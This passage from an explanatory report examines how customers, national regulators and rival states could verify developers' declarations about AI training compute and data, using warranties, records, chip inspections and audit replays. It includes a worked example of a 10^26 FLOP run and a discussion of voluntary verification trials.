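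A developer could also promise to pay its customers' legal costs if a copyright owner sued them over the training data. Customers can't inspect the data, but they would notice a lawsuit. A developer that knew much of its data was unlicensed would be unwise to make this promise. This kind of warranty can't cover an undeclared second model, because training one has no effect that the customer can observe.

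Publishing weights also limits what anyone can do after discovering a false claim. When testers found problems with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't have done so with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was downloaded more than 3 million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. A regulator could fine the developer of such a model but not recall the copies.

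Penalties between states are larger but less reliable. Baker and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, the loss of security guarantees or shared AI benefits, and even cyber or military attacks. Most of these also hurt the state that imposes them, so ideally the threat alone would prevent violations. A government that discovers a modest violation may decide that responding would hurt it more than the violation does, and a state that wants to cheat may count on this.

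Withdrawal is the most believable threat, because a state that catches its rival cheating has an obvious interest in resuming its own training. Shavit stresses that the scheme depends on the prover's continuing consent. In that sense, a treaty compels neither side, since each accepts inspections in exchange for the other's restraint. But a state that withdraws also loses the ability to inspect its rival, just when it has most reason to want it.

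### A company under its own government

A regulated company falls between the two cases. Its government can compel it to produce records. The government also usually has no reason to help the company cheat, so the regulator can trust evidence that a rival state would have to reject, such as the chipmaker's attestation and the cloud provider's bills.

Grossman distinguishes laws against fraud, which forbid false statements, from disclosure laws, which also require certain true ones. A company can lawfully say nothing about its training compute under California's SB 53, but the EU's AI Act requires most developers to document it. For those developers, a missing figure is a breach, whatever the reason. The AI Office can draw a conclusion from that, but customers can't, because they never see the documentation.

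A state's power to compel helps most with the guarantees that a developer can't provide alone. A government could require every cloud provider in the country to report large customers, then compare the reports with each company's declaration. If they matched, that would be good evidence that the company had done no undeclared large training runs in the country. A company would also find it difficult to acquire many hidden chips, since it would have to conceal the purchase, the electricity use and the staff from authorities that can search its premises. Neither of the laws just mentioned has created a system like this.

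Some problems remain even with full legal powers. A few documents added to the training data are still just as hard to find by random replay. A regulator may also lack the expertise to interpret the records, and a company can rent chips abroad, where the regulator has to ask another government for help.

Clear duties to report would help establish who was responsible for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider should usually notice a violation on its own machines before an international verifier would. If the provider reports it, suspicion falls on the customer, but a provider that stays silent may be an accomplice. The same test could apply to a government that should have noticed what a company on its territory was doing.

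Regulation can begin with a voluntary system. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes one in which companies report to the government but not to their competitors, which reduces the competitive harm from disclosure. Companies could pay a deposit when they join and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. A company that stopped reporting would lose money, so its silence would be more informative. Companies could still avoid reporting by never joining.

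A rival government would trust the regulator's findings much less, because the regulator may be protecting a favored domestic company, or the state may be conducting the secret training run itself.

### One run and three verifiers

Suppose a company trains an open-weight model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

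On H100s at 40% of their maximum speed, the run takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 32,000 chips for 90 days. The company has 100,000 chips in total. It declares the run truthfully, and three verifiers want to know whether to believe it.

A customer can check the signature, count the parameters and confirm that the published figures fit together. If the company rented the chips, the cloud provider can confirm the 69 million chip-hours. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed at most 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in that time.

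The company also lets an auditor replay 300 random steps out of a million. This takes about 29 chips for a month and, as calculated earlier, gives a 95% chance of catching an account in which 1% of the steps are false. The customer can therefore be fairly sure that the description is broadly right. But 1% of the steps covers about 330 billion tokens, so the customer can't rule out a substantial amount of undeclared text.

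**The company's own regulator** can ask about the other 68,000 chips. The declared run used 69 million of the 216 million chip-hours the company had available over 90 days. Suppose the regulator obtains records for the rest and can explain all but 5% of the total. The unexplained 10.8 million chip-hours could have provided 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at 40% of maximum speed, or 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> at full speed. If the records are complete, the company could have hidden a second run above the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on these chips, but not one of 10<sup>26</sup>.

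The declared run causes a different problem in California, where SB 53 applies above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The rounded token count puts the run almost exactly at that threshold, so the regulator would need the real figures, and a legal definition of which operations to count, before it could say whether the law applied.

**A rival state** cares most about a possible second, secret run. Suppose a treaty covers the same 100,000 chips, each of which logs a weight snapshot every ten days on average. A secret run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP over 90 days would need at least 12,900 chips at full speed. By the sampling formula described earlier, inspectors who examine six random chips a month, or 18 over the whole run, would have a 90% chance of catching it.

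This result depends on snapshot firmware that nobody sells yet, on inspectors who can detect tampering, and on transcripts that a state can't forge. It also applies only to registered chips. If the state had another 100,000 H100s in a hidden data centre, it could finish the run there in 29 days with the chips at 40% of their maximum speed, and the inspectors would find no sign of it on the 18 chips they check.

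| Verifier | May conclude | Can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Customer with an auditor | The developer signed these files, and its account of the run is broadly accurate | Undeclared data in less than 1% of steps; any other run |
| The company's own regulator | The company made no second run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on the chips in the records | A run of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP; chips rented secretly abroad |
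| Rival state with snapshots and inspections | A second run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on registered chips would probably have come to light | A run in a hidden data centre; a forged transcript that passes every test |

The rival state doesn't necessarily learn what the customer knows. If its inspectors check only for forbidden runs, they may not know whether the list of training data for the declared model is accurate.

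### Voluntary trials

Shavit suggests several steps that companies could take without a treaty. They could publish hashed transcripts of their large runs and help one another check them with simple tests. They could also practise chip inspections with non-profits and government bodies, build neutral clusters, and announce rules they would follow if their competitors did too. Baker and colleagues likewise call for voluntary pilots. They mention one in which the UK AI Security Institute worked with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using protected hardware to run confidential safety tests.

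Companies could use trials to find out how much storage a transcript needs, how often a failed chip interrupts the record, how long an inspection takes, and how much overhead verification adds. Shavit observes that developers would accept a 1% overhead far more readily than 20%, and that very strict measures have sometimes made states less likely to comply with arms control.

The false alarm rate would be among the most useful things to measure. Suppose 20 companies each submit five honest runs, and auditors replay 300 steps from each run without a false alarm. After those 30,000 replays, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000 (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A treaty that required a million replays a year might then produce up to 100 false accusations annually, any of which could start a diplomatic dispute. Negotiators would want to know the rate before deciding what happens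 after one failed replay.

To measure how many violations a scheme catches, some participants would have to cheat on purpose. A company could add undeclared data to a test run or hide a small training job among permitted work, without telling the auditor which run it had altered. This would show only how well the scheme catches cheats participants thought of. A state's specialists would have more time and could attack the chips themselves.

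Volunteers are also unlikely to be typical. Companies with tidy records and standard training methods can disclose most easily, so they will probably join first. A trial that works well for them may still fail for a company that changes its code every day or trains mainly by reinforcement learning. Treaty designers should therefore be especially interested in which companies declined and why.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* suggests that companies may improve their practices to look best in class, particularly when competitors make theirs public. If most large developers published hashed transcripts, customers could more easily notice a missing one and ask about it. Customers would also need to know which runs should have had a transcript.

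People may credit a voluntary certificate with more than it proves. A company might advertise a certificate for its released model as evidence that the company is responsible. A government might cite its companies' certificates to argue that it doesn't need inspectors. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, receivers were too trusting about information missing from a simple game, and an AI certificate leaves out far more.

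A certificate would be harder to misread if it showed which clusters it covered, whether the starting weights had a verified history, and what share of the developer's known compute the certified run used. For the company in the example, that share would be 32%.
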